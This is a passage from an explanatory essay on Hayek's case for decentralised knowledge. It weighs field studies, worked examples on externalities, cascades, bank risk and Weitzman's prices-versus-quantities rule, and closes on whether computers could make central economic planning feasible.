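The planning office's 20 trials would match those of 20 separate firms only if they were equally independent. If one committee chooses all 20 designs and wrongly assumes that people want leather boots, the trials will tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one success falls from 88% towards 10%. Anyone with an unusual idea must persuade the committee first. The committee may also be reluctant to end a failing trial, whereas a firm that nobody bails out cannot keep one going for long.

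The office could reduce these problems by letting each town choose its own design, pay for it and decide when to stop, but that would mean giving up much of its central control over boots.

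## Field evidence on moving decisions away from the centre

Economists have studied whether real organisations gain by letting people decide locally. Most of these studies measure performance, such as the prices officials pay or the share of projects they finish, rather than prediction. If people who decide locally do better, it may be because they know more or because they spend less time waiting for permission.

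### Buying stationery in Punjab

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the provincial government and 600 procurement officers, who buy everyday supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. An officer normally needs a government accountant to approve a purchase before the supplier is paid. The accountant can keep asking for more documents, and some leave many approvals until the end of the financial year.

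The researchers gave some officers, chosen at random, more autonomy. They could spend some cash without prior approval, and accountants could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third group got both, and the rest carried on as before.

Autonomy alone lowered prices by about 9% without lowering quality. Bonuses alone made little difference on average. Autonomy was assigned at random, so the result can't be due to the government giving its best officers more freedom.

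The result is only limited evidence for the value of local knowledge, because much of the saving probably came from avoiding delays in approval. Autonomy saved most where accountants tended to delay approvals. Where accountants were prompt, autonomy achieved little, but bonuses did lower prices. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment has good reason to charge more, however well the officer knows the local shops.

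The experiment also covered only standard goods, whose prices are easy to compare, and not complex equipment such as hospital scanners. The researchers did not test a single office buying paper in bulk for the whole province, which might have got a better price than any of the 600 officers.

### Building roads and dams in Nigeria

Construction projects vary much more than stationery. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) used engineers' independent assessments of about 4,700 projects run by Nigeria's civil service. Most involved construction, including roads, buildings and small dams (Rasul and Rogger, *Managing bureaucrats*). More than a third never started. The researchers also surveyed the organisations responsible and scored each on how much autonomy it gave its staff and how heavily it relied on incentives and monitoring.

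Completion rates were about 18% higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and about 14% lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. One possible reason is that no plan covers everything that can happen on a building site. If a flood washes away the access road, an engineer who is allowed to reroute the lorries loses a day, but having to write to the capital for permission could delay the work past the end of the dry season.

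But nobody assigned autonomy at random in Nigeria. A ministry may give more freedom to an agency that already finishes its projects, and send more inspectors to one that doesn't. Autonomy would then be a result of good performance as well as a cause. The Punjab experiment makes it more plausible that autonomy itself helps, though it took place in another country and involved a much simpler task. Completion is also a limited measure of success, because an agency can finish a project that isn't needed.

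### Factories in the 2008 recession

Hayek thought local knowledge mattered most when circumstances changed. The recession that began in 2008 gave economists a way to test this. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, compare two views of what a company should do in a crisis. On the "localist" view, plant managers should have more power because information from headquarters goes out of date faster. On the "centralist" view, headquarters should take charge because a crisis requires painful decisions, such as closing a plant, that the plant's own manager is unlikely to recommend.

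NBER's *Decentralization Helps Firms Cope with Downturns* summarises research based on two surveys, one of firms in ten wealthy countries and the other of American factories. Both recorded how much power headquarters had given to plant managers before the recession, so the answers do not merely reflect how firms reacted to it. The summary reports that in the industries that suffered most, firms that had delegated more were more likely to survive than centralised ones and had smaller falls in sales, productivity and profits.

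The hardest-hit industries were those whose exports fell most and those that make durable goods. Demand for durable goods drops sharply in a recession because families can put off buying a car or a fridge. Aghion and colleagues got similar results when they measured turbulence by how quickly products came and went, and by how much share prices moved. They also considered whether managers had worked harder for fear of bankruptcy, but found that this did not explain the difference.

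However, the firms had chosen their own structures. A company with capable plant managers is more likely to delegate to them, and it might have coped better anyway. Aghion and colleagues think delegation benefited the average firm in bad times but would be the wrong choice in many other environments. A company also has to choose its structure before it knows which conditions are coming, so the choice itself depends on a speculative prediction.

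### Grain quotas and the Chinese famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died of famine in rural China from 1959 to 1961. The harvest had fallen, but by far too little to explain this. In a 2010 draft of *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared calculated that food production in 1959 was 13% lower than the year before, but still almost three times what was needed to prevent deaths from hunger. Death rates were also higher in the rural regions that produced more food per person, the opposite of the pattern in normal years.

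*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the final version of the research, traces this reversal to how the state took grain from the countryside. The state based quotas on the harvest it expected and took a larger share from more productive regions. It could not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest.

A simplified example with two regions of equal population shows how such quotas can starve people in the region with better farmland. Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year, and planners set quotas that would leave 230 kilograms per person in both regions if the harvest were as large as they expect. The harvest is then 10% smaller than expected in both regions.

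| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota set in advance | 170 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 360 | 225 |
| Left after the quota | 190 | 205 |

The fertile region grew far more grain than the poor one, but only its people went hungry. A 10% error meant a loss of 40 kilograms per person in the fertile region and only 25 in the poor one, and because the quotas were fixed, the farmers bore the whole loss. If the planners could have changed the quotas to 160 and 25 kilograms, everyone would have had 200 kilograms left. The state would have collected 185 kilograms for every two people, only five less than planned.

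The planners in this example don't know the size of the harvest when they set the quotas, and they don't correct the quotas later. Misreporting, which plays no part in the example, was a separate problem in China. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform the economy within a few years, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. Suppose officials in the fertile region had led the planners to expect 440 kilograms per person instead of 400. The quota would have been 210, and farmers would have kept only 150. With honest reports, farmers would have kept 40 kilograms more, but they would still have been 10 short because of the error in the original forecast.

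The two problems can make each other worse. Like factory managers hoping for easier targets, villages had reason to understate what they could produce, and in 1959 the authorities searched for grain that they believed peasants were hiding. They could therefore mistake a truthful report of a bad harvest for an excuse. A rule that each village keeps 200 kilograms per person and sends the rest would have needed no forecast, but someone would still have had to count the grain honestly.

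The famine is the clearest case of premise (4) among these studies. The state acted on a forecast for the whole country, and local people could see in their own fields that it was wrong but had no power to change it. However, this is the record of one government, and not all of its mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. China increased its grain exports in 1959, and the party punished officials who criticised the Great Leap. Better information would not have helped if leaders had ignored it. The famine also does not show that a free market in grain would have fed everyone, because a market does not feed people who can't afford to buy.

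### What China learned from local trials

Since 1980 China's government has tried out hundreds of policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. This is the best real example of a central institution testing its plans first, which is the reply to premise (4). In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied how reliable the lessons from these trials were.

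One problem was that more than 80% of the trials took place in areas that were economically better off than the country as a whole, according to the 2021 working-paper version of *Policy Experimentation in China*. Wang and Yang attribute this largely to mismatched incentives between officials at different levels of government. An official whose career depends on a new policy has little reason to test it where it may fail. They also found that local politicians made an exceptional effort during the trials that could not be repeated when the policy became national. A mayor may find extra money and staff for a project that the capital is watching, but can't do so for every project.

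Suppose a policy raises incomes by 4% in rich counties and 1% in poor ones, and the country has equal numbers of each. The average effect would be 2.5%. If nine of the ten trial counties are rich, the trial shows 3.7%. If extra effort in the trial adds a percentage point, it shows 4.7%, nearly twice what the country will get. Choosing counties at random would remove the error caused by having too many rich counties, but not the error caused by the extra effort.

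A government that understood these biases could discount the trial results. Wang and Yang found that China's central government did not fully do so, and they conclude that national policies may be distorted as a result. They did not show that China would have done better without trials. Even a biased trial can reveal that a policy fails under favourable conditions, such as in a rich county with an enthusiastic mayor.

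The trials were local, but the centre still decided what to test and what to conclude. They are therefore fairly strong evidence about how a central institution learns, but weak evidence about decentralised systems. Firms can misread trials too, but they bear the loss, while officials who back an overrated policy may be promoted before the results come in.

### Retailers that took decisions away from their shops

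Some companies have centralised decisions and prospered. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies began running its shops through software controlled by headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount that the system used forecasts of customer traffic to instruct each shop when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

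Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. In 1987 it linked all its stores to its headquarters by satellite. By 1991 its software was using the stores' sales data to produce a separate restocking order for each store, and sharing the data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and how much.

Headquarters gave each shop its own instructions, so control was central but not uniform. The forecasts also covered short periods, which made them not very speculative. If a shop bakes too many cookies at noon, some are still unsold at three o'clock, and headquarters can use that information the next day, whereas the planning office in the shoe example had to wait a year for similar feedback.

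Chains like these have taken over much of American retailing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that single-location retailers' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017.

But neither the case histories nor these totals measure what companies gained by centralising decisions. A chain can also grow because it buys in bulk, borrows cheaply or runs better warehouses. Mrs. Fields was losing money and closing shops by the end of the 1980s, although that doesn't prove its software was at fault. Still, the growth of chains counts against any claim that the person on the spot always decides better. Walmart's customers were free to shop elsewhere, and many preferred its stores, which were run from Arkansas, to local shops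 run by their owners.

### Formulas against local judgement

A few field studies come closer to testing prediction. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, describes an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, where the government wanted to give money to poor households. In some villages, officials estimated each household's spending with a formula based on its possessions. In others, villagers met and ranked their neighbours from richest to poorest. The researchers compared the estimates and rankings with the spending households had reported.

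The formula put about 30% of households in the wrong group, and the villagers' error rate was about three percentage points higher. This counts against the view that neighbours must know best. But villagers were happier with the lists they had made themselves, and they seemed to have a different idea of who was poor. The researchers judged both methods by the government's definition, so the test may have missed part of what the villagers knew.

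*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, and presumably some did so because of something they had noticed in an interview. Managers who overruled it more often hired workers who, on average, left sooner. They may have been right in particular cases, but on the whole their private impressions made their decisions worse. As in Indonesia, the centre's tool had an advantage because the same kind of decision came up thousands of times and had a result that someone could record.

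### When delegation pays

Delegation seems to work best when local conditions change faster than the centre can respond, as they did in the recession and on Nigerian building sites. It loses much of its advantage when the centre sees the same facts as quickly as the people on the spot and the task repeats often enough for a formula to improve, as with selling cookies. Deciding what to do about a flooded road meets neither condition.

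How officials are monitored matters as much as the task they do, and the timing of the monitoring may matter most. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the Punjab experiment, suggests that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. A later audit doesn't delay payment to the supplier, and it can still catch an officer who pays a relative twice the normal price for paper.

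That works only if an auditor can tell a good result from a bad one. In a 2021 study of about 3,600 tasks in Ghana's civil service, Imran Rasul, Daniel Rogger and Martin Williams again found higher completion rates where staff had more autonomy, and the link was stronger for tasks whose completion was easier to verify afterwards. An auditor can look up the market price of paper, but the value of a diplomat's year of work is much harder to check, so a ministry that gives its diplomats more freedom may never find out whether the change helped.

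Nearly all these studies compare different degrees of delegation within organisations that still have a centre. The Punjab officers spent a budget that the province had set, and the plant managers worked for firms whose headquarters could dismiss them. The evidence therefore gives much more direct support to central institutions delegating particular decisions than to doing without a centre.

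## Where decentralised systems do worse

The officials and plant managers in those studies all worked under someone who could step in if the overall results were bad. The main objection to the argument for decentralisation is that a fully decentralised system may have no such person. Decentralised systems produce harmful emergent outcomes of their own, such as polluted rivers, market bubbles and bank crises, and often nobody involved can see the harm coming or has a reason to prevent it. A warning might prompt people to act if they hadn't seen the harm, but not if they have no reason to prevent it.

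### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one deciding. Suppose ten tanneries draw their water from the same lake. A tannery that dumps its waste in the lake instead of treating it saves £10,000 a year, but the dirtier water adds £2,000 to the yearly costs of every tannery, including the one that dumped. An owner is £8,000 better off dumping whatever the others do, so all ten dump. Each then saves £10,000 but pays an extra £20,000 because of the dirty water, which leaves it £10,000 a year worse off than if nobody had dumped.

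Every owner could know all these figures and still dump. Rahwan therefore separates the conflict between individual and collective interests from the problem of working out what a group should do. Hayek's argument addresses the second problem.

If the waste flows down a river instead, prices make matters worse. The tanneries' costs fall and leather becomes cheaper, so the shoe factories use more of it, responding to prices just as Hayek's tin users do.

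Ten owners might agree on a rule and watch one another, as the fishers at Alanya did. That is harder with ten thousand polluters, or when the victims live in another country. A government could charge for dumping. In this case it would need only a rough idea of the figures, because any charge above £8,000 a year would stop the dumping.

### Copying the people ahead

People may also reach the same wrong answer when each is trying to find the right one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

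Suppose shopkeepers decide one after another whether to stock a new boot. The boot is equally likely to sell well or badly, and a shop that stocks it gains as much if it sells well as it loses if it sells badly. Each shopkeeper has a private clue, such as a few customers' reactions, which is right 70% of the time. Shopkeepers can see what earlier ones decided, but not their clues.

The first shopkeeper follows her clue, so the second can infer it from her order. If his own clue agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both stock the boot, and the third shopkeeper has a bad clue. She knows that the first clue was good and that the second probably was, and together these outweigh her own. She puts the chance that the boot will sell at about 57% and stocks it.

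She would have stocked it whatever her clue, so the fourth shopkeeper learns nothing new from her order. He is in the same position as she was, so he also ignores his clue, and so does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

After two shopkeepers have ordered, there is a 59.5% chance of a cascade towards the right choice, a 19.5% chance of one towards the wrong choice, and a 21% chance that the next two start afresh. In the long run the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time. A shopkeeper relying only on her own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching hundreds of others hardly helps. If a hundred shopkeepers pooled their clues and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. Their knowledge is dispersed in the way Hayek described, but their orders stop reflecting it almost at once.

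Cascades also weaken the argument that a good idea rejected by one firm can get a second chance from another. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. Unless he is certain of his own judgement, he should lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee who hears of both rejections should lean further towards rejection.

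But cascades break easily. Everyone can work out that the boot's popularity is based on very few clues, so one reliable test in a trade magazine could end it. A central institution could publish such a test and leave the ordering to the shops. People who can see one another's clues are also less likely to stay wrong, because a long run of contrary clues will eventually change their minds. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) conclude that learning from others can combine information efficiently or block learning completely.

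Hayek's defenders also reply that the cost of stocking the boot is fixed in this example. If the wholesaler raised the price after each order to match the value implied by the orders, a shopkeeper with a bad clue would find the boot too expensive, and the next shopkeeper could learn from her refusal. Flexible prices can therefore prevent a cascade, provided they stay close to what things are worth.

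### Bubbles in the laboratory

Vernon Smith's traders quickly found the predicted price in 1962, but he later helped show that market prices can also be badly wrong. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) had people trade an asset over 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, the asset paid every holder the same dividend, drawn at random from a distribution that all the traders knew.

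Such an asset is easy to value. Suppose each dividend is equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, which is 24 cents on average. With 15 dividends to come, the asset is worth $3.60, and its value falls by 24 cents after each payment.

In 14 of the 22 experiments, the price rose well above the value of the expected dividends and then crashed. Williams and colleagues found that when bids and offers had been in balance, the price tended to fall by one expected dividend in the next period, as it should. When bids had outnumbered offers, the price tended to fall by less or rise. They attributed the extra bids to traders' hopes of selling at a profit. Someone who pays $3 for an asset worth $2 may understand the dividends but expect to resell it for $3.50.

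In laboratory markets, bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. Porter and Smith report in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that only experience shared by the whole group had reliably brought prices to the right level. Investors outside the laboratory rarely get to repeat the same market with the same people.

All the traders in these experimental markets had the same facts about dividends, but they didn't know what the others would do. The experiments are therefore a poor test of Hayek's claim that prices gather scattered local knowledge, but good evidence that a market can fail even when traders know the facts about what they are trading. They are weaker evidence that a central institution would do better. The experimenters could recognise a bubble because they had chosen the dividends, whereas a central bank worried about house prices does not know what houses are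 really worth.

### Banks that become alike

A decentralised system keeps mistakes small only if its members don't all fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in banking in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank can lower its own risk of failure by spreading its money over many kinds of asset, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they are more likely to fail at the same time.

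Suppose each kind of loan has a 9% chance of losing 15% of its value in a given year and a 1% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other kinds. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its assets.

| What two banks hold | Chance that a particular bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of loan each, farm loans for one and shop loans for the other | 10% | 1% |
| Half farm loans and half shop loans in both banks | 2.8% | 2.8% |
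| Half-and-half mixes with no kind of loan in common | 2.8% | 0.08% |

Moving from the first row to the second makes each bank much safer, because it can survive a moderate loss on one kind of loan. But a severe loss on either kind ruins both banks, so a double failure becomes nearly three times as likely. In this example, society is worse off if a double failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one. That is quite possible, because when only one bank fails, its customers can still borrow from the other.

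The third row is best for everyone, but no bank has a reason to aim for it. A bank's own risk is 2.8% whether or not its rival holds the same loans, and it may not know what its rival holds. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways from each other.

The 2008 financial crisis is a real example. Banks and investors in many countries had bought securities backed by American mortgages. Pooling mortgages from many regions protected them against a slump in one city but not against a fall in house prices across the country. Haldane and May note in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that the new financial instruments were designed to give individual institutions good returns at seemingly little risk, and that essentially nobody considered their effect on the whole system. The legal scholars Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2011) describe the firms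 as unable and unwilling to keep the system stable.

The damage then spread to firms that had made fewer mistakes. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says a crisis develops when many asset holders need cash at once and cannot sell quickly enough at a reasonable price. A bank with sound loans may have to sell them cheaply because other banks are selling too.

But banking before 2008 was only partly decentralised. Regulators supervised banks, and central banks lent to those in trouble. Neither the private firms nor the central institutions already watching them prevented the shared failure.

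### When to set a charge and when to set a limit

Even if somebody has to act for the whole system, they can leave many of the decisions to others. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared a regulator that orders a quantity from a firm with one that sets a price and lets the firm choose the quantity. Both are central controls, but a price lets the firm use what it knows about its own costs. Weitzman cited Hayek on why the regulator would never know those costs exactly, and added that even the firm's engineers could not say beforehand which method would be cheapest.

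The expected advantage of setting a price is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how much marginal cost rises with each further unit. B″ is how much marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each unit does less good than the last. A price is better than a fixed quantity if C″ is larger than the size of B″, and worse if it is smaller.

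Suppose a regulator wants a tannery to remove waste from its water. The regulator expects 100 tonnes to be the best amount, because removing the last tonne should cost £100 and bring £100 of benefit. Marginal cost rises by £2 with each tonne removed, so C″ = 2. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be £20 above or £20 below the regulator's estimate, so σ² = 400. The regulator can order the tannery to remove 100 tonnes or charge it £100 for every tonne it leaves in the water. The table compares two rivers when marginal cost turns out £20 higher than expected.

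| | River where B″ = −0.5 | River where B″ = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount to remove | 92 tonnes | 97.5 tonnes |
| Amount removed under the charge | 90 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Amount removed under the order | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Loss from missing the best amount under the charge | £5 | £225 |
| Loss from missing the best amount under the order | £80 | £25 |

If costs turn out £20 lower, the misses are the same size in the opposite direction. The charge is therefore £75 better in the first river and £200 worse in the second. The formula gives the same results: 400 × (−0.5 + 2)/8 = 75 and 400 × (−6 + 2)/8 = −200.

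In the first river, every tonne does nearly the same harm, so it makes sense for the tannery to clean less when cleaning is expensive. In the second, the harm from each further tonne rises steeply, as it might when the river is close to becoming unfit for swimming. The sharper the threshold, the more dangerous it is to rely on a charge. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would leave the number uncertain, and too few could be disastrous. A central order can therefore be the better choice even though the people receiving it know more about their costs than the regulator does, in which case premise (1) is true but the conclusion is false.

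The regulator does need to know roughly where the threshold is. If the river might become unfit for swimming at any pollution level within a wide range, the expected harm rises gradually across that range, so the advantage of a strict limit shrinks.

It also shrinks when there are many producers. Suppose several equal tanneries share the work on the second river, and the regulator's errors about their costs are independent. Some will find cleaning cheaper than expected and others more expensive, so their responses to a charge partly cancel out, and the charge shifts the work to those that can do it cheaply. With n tanneries, the charge's advantage over the order is 100 − 300/n pounds, so the two are equally good with three tanneries and the charge is £70 better with ten. If the same surprise raises every tannery's costs, their responses don't cancel out and the order is still better.

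Weitzman (2019) found that the original test can also apply when several governments share a pollution problem and respond to one another's policies. If their uncertainties are independent, each government does best to compare its own marginal benefits and costs when choosing between a price on pollution and a limit on its quantity.

### Coordinating without headquarters

Weitzman noticed that companies almost never run their own divisions by setting internal prices and telling managers to maximise profit. He wrote that the price system inside firms "does not itself pass the market test". But headquarters doesn't have to make the decisions instead, because managers can talk to each other.

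*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models the choice between central and local decision-making. Suppose a shoe company sells boots in two regions, and only each region's manager knows what width local customers need. The company loses money if a boot fits badly, and also if the two designs differ, because separate designs cost more to make. Headquarters wants the highest total profit, while each manager cares more about their own region. They can all exchange information, but nobody can promise in advance how they will use it.

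Suppose northern customers want a boot 10 millimetres wider than the standard one, southern customers want the standard one, and making the two boots similar matters as much as fit. If headquarters knew this, it would make the northern boot 6 millimetres wider than standard and the southern boot 4 millimetres wider. The northern manager wants a wider boot than that, so she exaggerates how wide a boot her customers want. Headquarters expects this, so it learns only roughly what they need. The more similarity matters, the more headquarters compromises and the more she wants to exaggerate.

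When the managers talk to each other and then choose their own designs, a greater need for coordination instead makes exaggeration less useful, because each has more reason to take notice of the other's plans. Suppose each manager gives their own region three times as much weight as the other region. If fit and similarity matter equally, a manager would like headquarters to overestimate the local need by 29%, and the other manager to overestimate it by 74%. If similarity matters ten times as much as fit, the figures are 47% and 53%.

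Alonso and colleagues find that headquarters should decide when coordination is very important and local managers strongly favour their own regions. Headquarters always receives better information than the managers give each other, but this advantage almost disappears when coordination is very important. Because managers also know their own regions exactly, they can do better than headquarters even then, if they care enough about each other's results.

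General Motors is one of their examples. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange information and settle differences, while the division managers kept their authority. The company's apparent success suggests that this arrangement can work, though it doesn't test the model.

The tanneries and the banks are closer to the case where the centre should decide. A tannery that ignores families downstream is as biased towards itself as it can be, and talking to those families will not change that. But headquarters in the model cares only about the total, and officials may also care about their own careers, as China's policy trials showed.

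### General rules and central errors

Hayek thought governments could act on some such harms. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman (2016), in *Hayek's Political Theory, Epistemology, and Economics*, points out that Hayek accepted a wide range of regulation and public services, as long as the government acted through general rules and did not interfere with prices. He opposed running a whole economy by a single plan.

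A general rule requires only a pattern prediction. A government that charges for dumping in the lake needs to predict that tanneries will dump less when dumping costs more, but not how each one will treat its waste or which will close. Weitzman mentions a similar scheme by the economist John Dales, in which the government fixes total pollution and firms buy and sell the rights to it. The limit keeps pollution below a threshold, while the firms use their own knowledge to decide who cleans up.

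This works well for many kinds of pollution, though someone must still choose the charge or the limit, and a mistake in either affects every firm. It works less well for banks. Even a general rule that rewards banks for being different from one another needs a regulator who can see what they all hold and judge which assets are likely to fall together.

Hayek's defenders can also reply that central remedies cause new errors. According to Moore's *Architects and Engineers* (2021), Friedman argues in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) that a policymaker needs to know which problems are real and serious, what causes them, what would solve them, and what drawbacks the solution would have, including unintended ones. The last three depend on predicting behaviour, and people may respond to the same incentive in different ways. Econlib quotes an example in which an economist creates an incentive that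 should make one action the best choice, but some people think another is better. A tannery charged a fee for dumping waste in the lake might treat the waste, bury it in a field or bet that no inspector will come.

Before 2008, American rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities than against the mortgages themselves. This gave banks a shared reason to buy the assets that later failed together.

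A bad outcome in a decentralised system is not enough to justify central action, because these errors could make the remedy worse than the problem. But a government that knows each owner around the lake loses £10,000 a year can still reasonably risk a crude charge. The case for acting is much weaker when officials merely suspect that an asset is overpriced.

### Whether the argument defeats itself

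Friedman's criticism of policymakers also applies to people who recommend decentralisation. Moore explains that Friedman uses "technocrat" for anyone who sees politics mainly as solving social problems, even an ordinary voter with no expertise. Someone who wants to abolish the shoe-planning office because people would then get better shoes is predicting how a whole society will respond. If nobody can make such predictions reliably, this one may be no better than the office's forecast for boots.

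Friedman finds two conflicting theories of knowledge in Hayek's work. In the well-known one, people hold scattered knowledge and prices transmit it. In the other, which Hayek developed in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology, people interpret everything they perceive based on past experience, and their interpretations can be wrong. On this view, shopkeepers, like planners, have fallible opinions about boots. The laboratory traders fit the second theory better, since they had all the facts about dividends and still paid too much.

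Friedman proposes an "exitocracy", which, according to Econlib, would replace targeted interventions with a general policy of making it easier for people to leave a situation they dislike and look for a better one. A customer whose boots hurt can try another shop without understanding the shoe trade. But a family living beside a polluted river can leave only by moving house, and hardly anyone can leave a financial crisis. Moore objects that an exitocracy would also need experts to design it. He distinguishes "engineers", who keep intervening to solve particular problems, from "architects", who design the system in which other people choose, and argues that Friedman pays too little attention to the architects.

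Hayek partly answers the objection with his point about general rules. He can also recommend decentralisation without contradicting himself, because doing so requires only a pattern prediction, such as that shops will restock what sells.

But the prediction can still be false, and the same kind of reasoning also predicts harm. If it justifies expecting well-stocked shops, it also justifies expecting tanneries to foul a shared lake and banks with the same assets to fail together. A central institution also writes the rules. A badly designed bankruptcy law affects every firm in the country, so premise (4) applies to whoever writes it.

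How much this matters depends on whether anyone can test the change first. A government could let the shops in one province order their own boots and see within a season whether the shelves were full. If it abolished its capital rules for banks, it might see good results for twenty years before discovering that the banks had all bought the same loans.

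## Whether computers and AI remove the limits

Governments would have less need for trials if they could calculate the results of their decisions in advance. Oskar Lange came to believe that computers would let them. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that he would now answer Hayek by having a computer solve the planner's equations, which would take less than a second. The Cosmos Institute essay quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". On this view, the planning board he had proposed in 1936 needed trial and error only because nobody could solve the equations directly.

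Lange accepted that some problems would be too large for any computer, and that markets could still handle those. He thought computers would help most with long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to what people will want by the time a new factory opens. Shopkeepers can't learn this from their current stock either.

### Early attempts

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help run the economy. The idea worried the American government enough for the CIA to set up a task force. But the system would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the Soviet authorities never funded it.

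In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a system for monitoring nationalised industries. Factories sent figures such as output and absences by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked them for unusual changes. The system was designed to warn a factory's managers first and to alert a higher level only if they had not solved the problem within a set time.

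During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, the Chilean government used Cybersyn's telex network to find out where goods were running short and to direct the lorries that were still working. Quick communication between people contributed more to this success than the computer's calculations did. The military coup of 1973 ended the project while much of it was still a prototype. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) treats Cybersyn as an example of planning by feedback, not as proof that anyone could find the best plan for a national economy.

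### Making a plan add up

Cottrell and Cockshott wanted to go much further and plan production in detail, using physical quantities and hours of labour. The first task is to make the plan consistent, so that every factory gets the materials it needs.

Suppose it takes half a unit of coal to generate a unit of electricity, and a fifth of a unit of electricity to mine a unit of coal. Households want 100 units of electricity. Generating it takes 50 units of coal, and mining that coal takes another 10 units of electricity. Those 10 units need 5 more units of coal, which need 1 more unit of electricity, and so on. The totals soon settle at about 111 units of electricity and 56 of coal. For any number of goods, planners can write the problem as

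x = Ax + d,

where x lists how much of each good to produce, d lists what households want, and A records how much of each good it takes to make each of the others.

The same method can count labour. If a unit of electricity takes one hour of direct work and a unit of coal takes two, the total labour needed for a unit of electricity, including the coal, is about 2.2 hours. This gives planners the kind of common unit that Mises thought they would lack. But it leaves out the scarcity of things that people cannot make more of, such as fertile land, so two projects that need the same number of hours can differ greatly in what society gives up for them.

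Modern computers can easily do these sums. Suppose an economy has ten million products, and each uses a hundred others directly. Each round of the calculation takes a billion multiplications, so an ordinary computer can do twenty rounds in minutes. In a test by Fernández Salguero, ninety rounds for 2,600 goods took less than a hundredth of a second. These speeds do not refute Hayek, who said in his Nobel lecture that the calculation would be easy once someone had the facts.

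### Finding the best plan

A consistent plan can still be bad, because planners can usually use the same resources in more than one way. Suppose a workshop has 120 hours of labour and 100 sheets of leather. A pair of boots takes two hours and one sheet, while a bag takes one hour and one sheet. If planners value boots at £30 a pair and bags at £20 each, the best plan is 20 pairs of boots and 80 bags, worth £2,200.

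With one more sheet of leather, the workshop could make 19 pairs of boots and 82 bags, worth £2,210 in total. That is £10 more than before, so the sheet is worth £10 to the workshop, even if nobody has ever traded one. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered in the late 1930s that this kind of calculation, now called linear programming, yields a value for every scarce input. This partly answers Mises, who thought that machines and coal could have no price unless people traded them. However, the calculation requires values for the finished goods, here £30 for a pair of boots and £20 for a bag. Planners could take these from a market in consumer goods, as Lange had proposed.

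The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how the work of finding the best plan grows with the number of goods in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With a standard method, the time needed grows roughly as the number of goods to the power of 3.5. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables, about the number of products in the Soviet economy, in one second. A problem a thousand times larger would then take

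1,000^3.5 ≈ 32 billion seconds,

or about a thousand years.

Planners could easily face a problem that large. Boots in one town in October are a different good from boots in another town in March, so tracking 20 regions and 50 weeks multiplies the number of goods by a thousand. At this rate of growth, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about seven times as many goods in the same time.

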